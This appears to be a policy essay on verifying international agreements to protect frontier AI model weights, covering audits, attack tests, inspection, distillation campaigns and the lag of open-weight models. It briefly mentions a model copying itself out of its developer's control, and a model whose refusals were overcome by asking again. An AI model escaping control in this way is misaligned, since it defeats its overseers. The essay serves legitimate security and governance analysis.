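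A domestic auditor can see much more without sending any details abroad. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The audits would cover theft as well as misuse and other risks. At the first level, which is possible now, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months on the company, read internal documents and interview staff in several departments. Brundage and colleagues expected this to become possible by mid-2026 if auditors and companies standardised their methods and found ways to protect confidential information.

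Both levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception, which is what a rival government would worry about. The third level involves several years of oversight by auditors who may examine anything that concerns them. The fourth adds continuous checks designed to catch active deception and provide what Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" confirmation. They judged in January 2026 that neither was yet feasible.

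Auditors at the fourth level would have a full understanding of a company's systems, hardware and governance, which a foreign spy would also want. A government could give the access this requires to auditors from its own country, but its rival would then have to trust people who are subject to that government's laws and may depend on its goodwill. If the rival sent its own auditors, it would trust the result, but the host would have to let them study its defences.

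Even an honest auditor can miss weaknesses by checking the wrong systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well while leaving its training systems or stored weights exposed. It may also have put custom models in a customer's data centre, which an auditor could overlook.

An audit can also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption stops being true. Under an international agreement, however, a foreign government that saw a finding withdrawn would know that something had changed in the developer's defences, and roughly when.

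In peer review, foreign experts see the site for themselves, as they do when states invite the IAEA to review nuclear security. The host could choose experts from countries it doesn't fear, show the most sensitive details to only one or two of them, and stop them from taking notes away. A confidentiality agreement would bind the experts, but an intelligence service could still persuade one of them to talk later. Peer review may therefore work best among allies.

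### Sending in a friendly burglar

In an attack test, a team tries to steal the weights or a harmless stand-in file. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's code of practice already calls on providers of the most capable models to assure their security through independent testing and simulated attacks, among other measures.

Such a test provides much better evidence than a clean record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a testing team breaks into 20 per cent of secured developers and 80 per cent of unsecured ones. If the team fails, the probability that the developer is secured rises from 50 to 80 per cent. After two independent failures, it is 94 per cent.

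This test depends on surprise. If an unsecured developer knew the date and brought in extra guards, the team might break into only 40 per cent of such developers. A failed break-in would then raise the probability that a developer is secure to only 57 per cent, little more than a single clean year would.

It is also hard to find testers who are both trusted and skilled enough. To show that a developer meets RAND's SL5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states, a team would have to attack about as well as those states do. Most people who can do that work for the governments whose spying the defences are meant to stop. A team from a small neutral country might earn everyone's trust, but its failure to get in would show only that the developer could keep out attackers of similar skill. A realistic test would also include attempts to bribe technicians or plant a recruit, and few governments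 would let foreigners try that on their citizens.

The testers would need rules about what they could disclose and to whom. They could give the developer the full findings and give other states only a verdict, after the developer had had time to fix the faults. A rival that heard of a failed test immediately would know that the developer had a weakness and might hurry to find it. For a standard at SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and terrorists, commercial testers might be good enough, and the verdict would reveal less about how the developer would resist an attack by a state.

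### Proofs that reveal little

Technical methods could in theory let a developer prove its compliance without exposing its defences. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model had produced a particular answer without showing anyone the weights. Confidential computing uses hardware for a similar purpose. A chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't look into, and confirms which program it is running.

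In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that confidential computing might be very useful for checking agreements between states. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. They also found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

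Most of this research is about how a state uses its chips, such as whether it is secretly training a large model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to produce evidence about a cluster's computing from the data that enters and leaves it, without a processor that both sides must trust. This evidence might also help show that nobody had sent out a file as large as a set of weights, though the paper doesn't propose this use.

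Technical proofs suit the hardware and software parts of security, but no mathematical proof can show that a guard is awake or that a technician hasn't taken a bribe. A spy who finds the hardware and software too well defended will target the staff instead.

A lower-tech check may be more useful in the near term. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the rate at which data can enter and leave a group of chips, so that the chips can be used to answer questions in text but not as part of a large training run spread over several sites. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors with physical access could check it without seeing any code. A similar limit would slow someone stealing the model, which is why RAND recommended limits on outgoing data at SL4. Inspectors could measure the capacity of every link that leaves the building without learning anything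 about the model.

Knowing the limit on how fast data can leave a network would hardly help a thief, who would still have to take the weights out slowly. Knowing that the weights must stay on an isolated network would hardly help either. But a list of the events that set off an alarm would help, because the thief could avoid them. Cryptographers have long tried to design systems that stay secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. Negotiators could apply the same test to each item in a security standard, and allow foreign inspection only of the measures that would still work after a rival had studied them.

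An inspector would still have to enter the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Seals and cameras would help if both sides trusted the manufacturers.

### Shared standards without shared secrets

Governments could also cooperate on the standard itself before agreeing to inspections. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four areas of technical AI safety: verification methods, shared protocols, infrastructure and model evaluation. They asked whether joint work in each area might advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm. They judged that rivals could cooperate most easily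 on verification methods and protocols.

The protocols Bucknall and colleagues propose include standards for protecting weights. Each developer would keep its own measures confidential, while researchers from several countries worked on three common problems. These include developing cryptographic protocols suited to very large sets of weights, and finding ways for third parties to verify that suitable security is in place without gaining access to the weights. For verification, they look to nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent.

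The remaining problem concerns hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store secret keys and use them without letting anyone copy them. If a developer kept its weights encrypted and the keys in such a module, a thief who copied the file could not run the model. The weights must be decrypted while the model is answering questions, so the module must work closely with the chips that run the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on how the modules connect to other equipment, so that each country could build its own.

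One precedent is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), through which countries have agreed on cryptographic standards while keeping their own secure implementations. Rivals have also shared protective technology directly. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for nuclear weapon locks, a technology it later refused to discuss with China. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides stood to gain from preventing an accident, and that early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. The lesson for AI may be to share basic methods early, before they become entangled with each side's most advanced systems.

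Bucknall and colleagues argue that the countries should share only high-level protocols and that the work must not reveal weaknesses in existing systems. They warn that inspectors who enter a data centre to count chips could also learn how it is secured. A state that helps to build a checking device could also hide a backdoor in it and later use it to fake its own compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

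Governments and companies also try to shape international standards to their own advantage. A security standard that required one country's hardware would give that country's firms a market and perhaps help its spies. The standard could avoid this by specifying what a device must do and letting each country choose the supplier.

The Open Skies Treaty limits what inspectors can learn. Members may fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before the flight, or supply its own. An AI agreement could similarly have the inspected party provide the measuring instruments and let the inspectors test them first. Both sides would then know in advance what the inspection could reveal.

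### Inspection in MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed recent draft of an inspection system is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its 15 articles, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and restrict some AI research. States would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility. The draft would require far more of governments than a duty to secure, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

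None of the articles obliges states to protect their developers' weights from theft. Better security against terrorists and rogue states appears only in an appendix, among the things governments could do today. But the draft does cover confidentiality during inspections. Foreign inspectors could review the code and data for medium-sized training runs under supervision, with a log of what they looked at, but they couldn't remove data or storage devices from the site. Facilities that matter to national security could have more automated monitoring and give foreigners less physical access.

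If a state suspected a violation, it could ask for a surprise "challenge" inspection like those in the chemical weapons treaty. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another member state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the host and the requesting state would have to approve the inspectors, who could report only what was relevant to the agreement. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

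These rules would limit spying under cover of inspection, but they would also let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. The coalition's executive council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and those two countries would be its first members.

Surprise visits would also be less useful for checking security than for finding forbidden data centres, as Scher and colleagues intend. A data centre is hard to remove in 24 hours, but a careless developer could lock the doors, close unused accounts and have staff wear badges in that time. Inspectors would mainly catch faults that take longer to fix, such as the lack of an isolated network. Satellites can help to find hidden data centres, but they can't show whether a data centre is well guarded.

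The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. Employees know better than any visitor whether colleagues follow the security rules, so their evidence would be valuable. However, an employee who told a foreign government about weak points in his employer's defences would be leaking sensitive information, which those defences are meant to prevent. An agreement on security would need a channel for sending such reports to the home regulator or a joint body, which could confirm that a problem existed without passing on the details.

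### Whether a careless state punishes itself

Much of this apparatus would be unnecessary if a state that neglected its developers' security mainly hurt itself. Its rivals would steal its best models, and its companies would lose their advantage. Other governments could then rely on its self-interest, and the agreement would need little more than published laws and an occasional meeting.

A leading state that fears theft by a rival would want good security even without a treaty. A state with less advanced models has a weaker incentive. The incentive to prevent theft by criminals and terrorists is weakest, because part of the harm falls on other countries.

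The earlier example of two equal states exposed to theft by third parties gives a rough idea of how often the checks must detect cheating. Each state had a net gain of 6 if both secured their developers, and 8 if it cheated unnoticed while the other complied. Suppose the other state stops securing its own developer as soon as it detects the cheating, which leaves both with nothing. If p is the chance of detection, the expected gain from cheating is 8 × (1 − p), which is less than the 6 from complying once p exceeds 25 per cent.

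On these numbers, an agreement could work even if checks missed most violations, but waiting for thefts to come to light would not be enough. In the clean-record example, an unsecured developer had only a 9 per cent chance of a discovered theft each year, and discovering one would not prove that its government had broken a promise. Modest audits or attack tests might reach 25 per cent, but a self-report with no outside check probably wouldn't.

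Spying would only partly solve the problem of checking compliance. A government whose agents had broken into a rival's laboratory would know how weak the security was, but it would rarely complain, because a complaint would reveal the break-in and might lead the developer to fix the fault.

Self-interest is also unreliable where a country stores someone else's weights. If a thief takes an American model from a data centre abroad, much of the loss falls on the American developer. But checking is easier in this case, because the developer can design the defences itself and make inspection a condition of sending the weights. Inspections would reveal few secrets that it didn't already know. Checking is hardest when a state's own developers could harm outsiders and no outsider has helped with the developers' defences. The American and Chinese governments would each face this problem in checking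 the other country's developers.

### Keeping the standard current

A government could pass every check and still have insecure developers if the checks measured compliance with an outdated standard. Standards become outdated as attackers find new flaws, AI makes attackers more capable, and developers move their models to new kinds of hardware. In the earlier example, a developer could follow every rule while its yearly risk of theft rose from 5 to 30 per cent.

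The kinds of theft a standard has to cover can change too. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that, under the EU's code of practice, developers should guard against a model copying itself out of their control. A list of measures written only with human thieves in mind might leave this out. Under the code, security is also a continuing responsibility, and developers set their security goals according to foreseeable threats. Such broad principles remain useful as threats change but are hard to check from abroad.

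An agreement could set the aim in the treaty and list the measures in a technical annex, which governments could revise without seeking parliamentary approval again.

Scher and colleagues propose something similar in their draft. The head of its technical body could change certain limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. Formal amendments would need the council's consensus. All members would meet every three years to review the agreement. Scher and colleagues chose three years instead of the five usual for nuclear and biological weapons treaties because AI changes quickly, and they thought even three might be too long.

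Three years between revisions of the annex is too long for a security standard. In an emergency, a technical body could order developers to install a software fix or shut off a means of remote access, and they could comply within days. But it couldn't expect them to rebuild a data centre in 30 days. The annex would need separate deadlines for changes to buildings, with enough notice for companies to include the new requirements in their next construction plans.

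The veto is a bigger problem, because if either the United States or China could block a stricter rule, the standard would fall behind whenever one of them found the new rule expensive or wanted to leave a flaw unfixed for its spies to use. Negotiators could instead let a revision recommended by the technical body take effect unless both governments rejected it. Each government would then risk having to impose a costly rule that its rival supported. It might accept that risk more readily if it could exempt its own developers from a revision, provided it told the others.

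Certificates should also expire. If a developer's certificate lasted six months and named the version of the standard the auditor used, other governments could see how current the certificate was without learning anything about the developer's defences.

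## Whether guarding weights matters when capabilities spread by other routes

Even perfect security would keep a capability private only until others obtained it another way. A different developer may publish the weights of a comparable model, train an imitation through distillation, or work out the same methods independently. If that takes only a few months, states would be funding guarded buildings and vetted staff, and accepting slower research, for that short a delay. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the other routes are and whether they can reproduce the models thieves most want.

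### How distillation works

Distillation requires access to another model's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says Chinese companies reach the model through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

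The company then writes prompts aimed at one skill, such as programming, and sends variations of them tens of thousands of times. It may collect the answers, ask the model to write out the reasoning behind an answer, or have it grade the work of the company's model. Finally, the company trains its own model on the results.

In distillation, the original weights never leave the developer's servers, so the company doing it needs its own model to train, along with chips and engineers. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but can't capture a whole model. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's skills, including those a distiller wouldn't think to ask about, and can modify the model freely.

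Stolen weights would also make distillation easier. The technique originally trained a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigned to each possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that commercial services don't reveal enough for this. A thief with the weights could read the probabilities directly, and the developer couldn't cut off access by closing an account.

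### What the accusations amount to

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

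Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip export controls, which it says the findings justify. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published.

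On 8 September, three US agencies issued an advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies inferred from the scale that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. In April, China's embassy in Washington had dismissed a similar White House claim as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

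The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much the companies gained. In an independent estimate for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3 held about 20 billion. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect.

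Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to what Chinese developers had achieved. To train the best models, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to make those attempts itself, so another model's answers can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a practitioner at the AI company Zyphra, likewise describes distilled data as mostly a way to get a model started before the stage that brings the large gains.

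Other estimates are higher. Anson Ho of Epoch AI tentatively concludes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that distillation could let a developer match a rival's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distillation works less well as the imitating model gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent on mathematics competition problems. A distilled model of nearly the same working size scored 72.6 per cent, but one about a twentieth of that size scored 28.9 per cent.

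According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. Based on computing power alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind, but their test scores put them about six and a half months behind. If the estimate attributes the whole difference to distillation, it leaves out Chinese researchers' own ideas and the methods they learned from published papers, so half the gap is more plausible as an upper limit than as a best guess. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese companies followed so closely.

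For a rival developer, distillation is a partial substitute for theft. A criminal or terrorist group is unlikely to have the staff and chips to distil a frontier model, but it can download one whose weights a company has published.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of how long published models take to match the best private ones. The most detailed public test for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. It also had models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

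Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best private models from four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The table's two hacking results from July are from AISI, and the other results are from Epoch AI.

| What the researchers compared | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
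| Overall capability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Overall capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Attack on a simulated network | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Overall hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates differ partly because open models are closer to the frontier at some skills than at others. A long attack requires planning as well as technical knowledge, and AISI could not tell which of these GLM-5.2 lacked when it stalled. AISI also regards its network result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind.

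The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, and Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Tests may also overstate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured copy will score below the model's real ability.

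Most of these figures also measure how long ago private models reached the level that open models have reached now. A government worried about theft needs to know how long open models will take to reach today's private frontier, which can be longer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, distinguishes these two measures.

Epoch AI's capability scores illustrate how far open models trail closed ones. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Open models had gained about 5 points in the previous four and a half months, from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K2.6. At that rate, they would need about seven more months to match GPT-5.5 Pro. These figures are rough, since the uncertainty range for Kimi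 K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159.

### What a theft would save the thief

Suppose a developer starts selling access to a model, and six months later another company publishes the weights of an equally capable one. A criminal group that steals the first model's weights on the day of release gets that capability six months early. If it steals them four months later, it gains two months, and after the second model is published it gains almost nothing. If the theft is equally likely on any day in the six months, the average gain is three months. With a lag of four to seven months, securing a released model's weights delays wider access to its capabilities by at most about that long.

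This benefit is modest but recurs with each new model, because outsiders remain several months behind as long as security holds and the lag stays the same. AISI sees these months as time for defenders with access to the best private models to prepare before others can use similar abilities without safeguards.

A recent experiment illustrates how defenders could use the time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If a browser maker had seen a private model do this half a year earlier, it could have shortened the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. It would have had no such warning if thieves had obtained the private model on its release.

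A few months' delay may still not justify the most expensive defences, because a criminal group that can wait could use an openly released model instead of stealing a private one. AISI found that running GLM-5.2 through the simulated network cost about $46, compared with $85 for the private models it resembled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied when the testers asked again.

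### Where the months add up

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a longer lead if the developer has not released the model, because competitors can't distil it without access. If a developer uses a model internally for five months before selling it, and an open equivalent appears six months after sales begin, a theft at the start of internal use gives the thief an 11-month head start. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release from April until at least November 2026, so a theft in April would have given the thief a longer lead than the lag for released models suggests.

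The measured lag is also not enough to predict when open models will match Mythos. AISI described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, but cautioned that its results did not show whether open models would make similar jumps. AISI and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was the best open-weight model yet at offensive hacking but remained far behind the leading American models.

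Algorithmic secrets can also keep their value after a comparable model is public. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final training of the models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments to find out what worked. A competitor that stole the results could skip many of those experiments. Downloading a public model usually wouldn't reveal those results, because companies that publish weights often withhold their training data and code.

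Such secrets leak, and others rediscover them. Toner cites an attacker who entered OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. To reproduce a result, a rival may need only to know that it is possible. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, according to Epoch AI.

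A standard for frontier developers could also miss theft from their suppliers. Toner reports that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that provides training data to leading American developers. Much of the data could probably help a competitor train a model.

Open models may fall further behind the frontier. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to match the scale of the data centres that American companies are building. American developers can also make more use of their best models to speed up their own research. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. If open models fell 12 months behind instead of six, the most time a thief could save by stealing a released model would double.

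The evidence for a growing lag is mixed so far. AISI found that the lag on hacking tasks shrank from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's overall measure rose from three months to four. Chinese companies may obtain more chips by renting or smuggling them, and a new method could let someone with few chips catch up quickly. But if American developers blocked distillation or kept more models to themselves, they would close some of the cheaper routes and make stealing weights more attractive.

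### Chinese developers begin to hold back

Open release has depended heavily on Chinese companies, and in the second half of 2026 several of them became more cautious. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai announced a two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai used the time to run tests and strengthen controls. Ding and Anderson report that it also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the release.

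In November, Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. China had published a draft export ban in October, so the companies may have been anticipating the ban as much as acting on their own concerns.

Xiaojian Li of the safety company Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that removing material about hacking from a model's training data makes misuse harder but doesn't eliminate the risk. Someone with the weights can train the model further and restore part of what the developer left out. If the developer also keeps a version with its hacking abilities intact, thieves will have more reason to steal that version than to download the public one.

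These changes make a shared security standard more useful and would spread its burden more evenly, since Chinese developers would have more private models to guard. Open models would also lag further behind the frontier if the best Chinese models stayed private, even if Chinese developers kept pace with American ones.

However, release policies can change again within months. Ho observes that Meta campaigned for open models in 2024 and later moved away from them, while the Chinese company Baidu moved toward them after DeepSeek's success. An agreement written for the release policies of late 2026 might soon cover far more or far fewer models than its parties expected.

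### Whether the agreement should cover open release

If the aim is to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, it seems inconsistent to require eight layers of defence around one company's weights while another company publishes a model that is nearly as dangerous. An agreement limited to theft would also give developers a small incentive to publish their weights, because they would no longer have to pay to guard them. On this view, governments should agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish, and include that limit in the security agreement.

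*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a graded approach in which a developer may openly release a more capable model only after showing that it can reduce the risks. They found no common standard for such decisions, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China. Researchers anywhere can download and test a published model, so neither government has to trust the other or admit inspectors. They suggest starting with a technical working group, which could later develop shared standards and perhaps limits on certain capabilities.

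Testing published models against a rule on releases would avoid much of the difficulty of inspecting defences, but it would come too late to prevent the harm. By the time researchers find that a model breaks the rule, thousands of people may have copied it. To prevent a dangerous release, governments would have to see test results before the weights were published, and each might suspect the other of hiding the worst results.

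The main argument for keeping open release out of the agreement is that fewer governments would sign if it were included. Loke and Casper note that American policy endorses open models as a source of innovation, while China treats them as part of its industrial strategy and a way to weaken chip controls. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories backed a declaration in favour of open-source AI. Many countries without a frontier developer rely on downloaded models that no foreign company can switch off. A government might readily promise to prevent the theft of model weights but refuse to promise that its companies won't release their own.

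Security protects a developer's choice about who may have its model, whereas a limit on release overrides that choice. Someone who thinks open models do more good than harm can therefore support strict protection for the models that developers decide to keep private. Adding a release rule to the agreement would lose that person's support and delay protection for unreleased models, where security gains the most time.

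A narrower provision might keep most of these supporters. States could require developers to guard every frontier model until its release, and to test its hacking ability before publishing the weights, without agreeing on which models developers must withhold. Z.ai's two-week delay is a small precedent. The provision would give software makers some warning and require Chinese and American developers to protect their models during the months when a theft would do the most harm, though it wouldn't stop a determined company from publishing a dangerous model.
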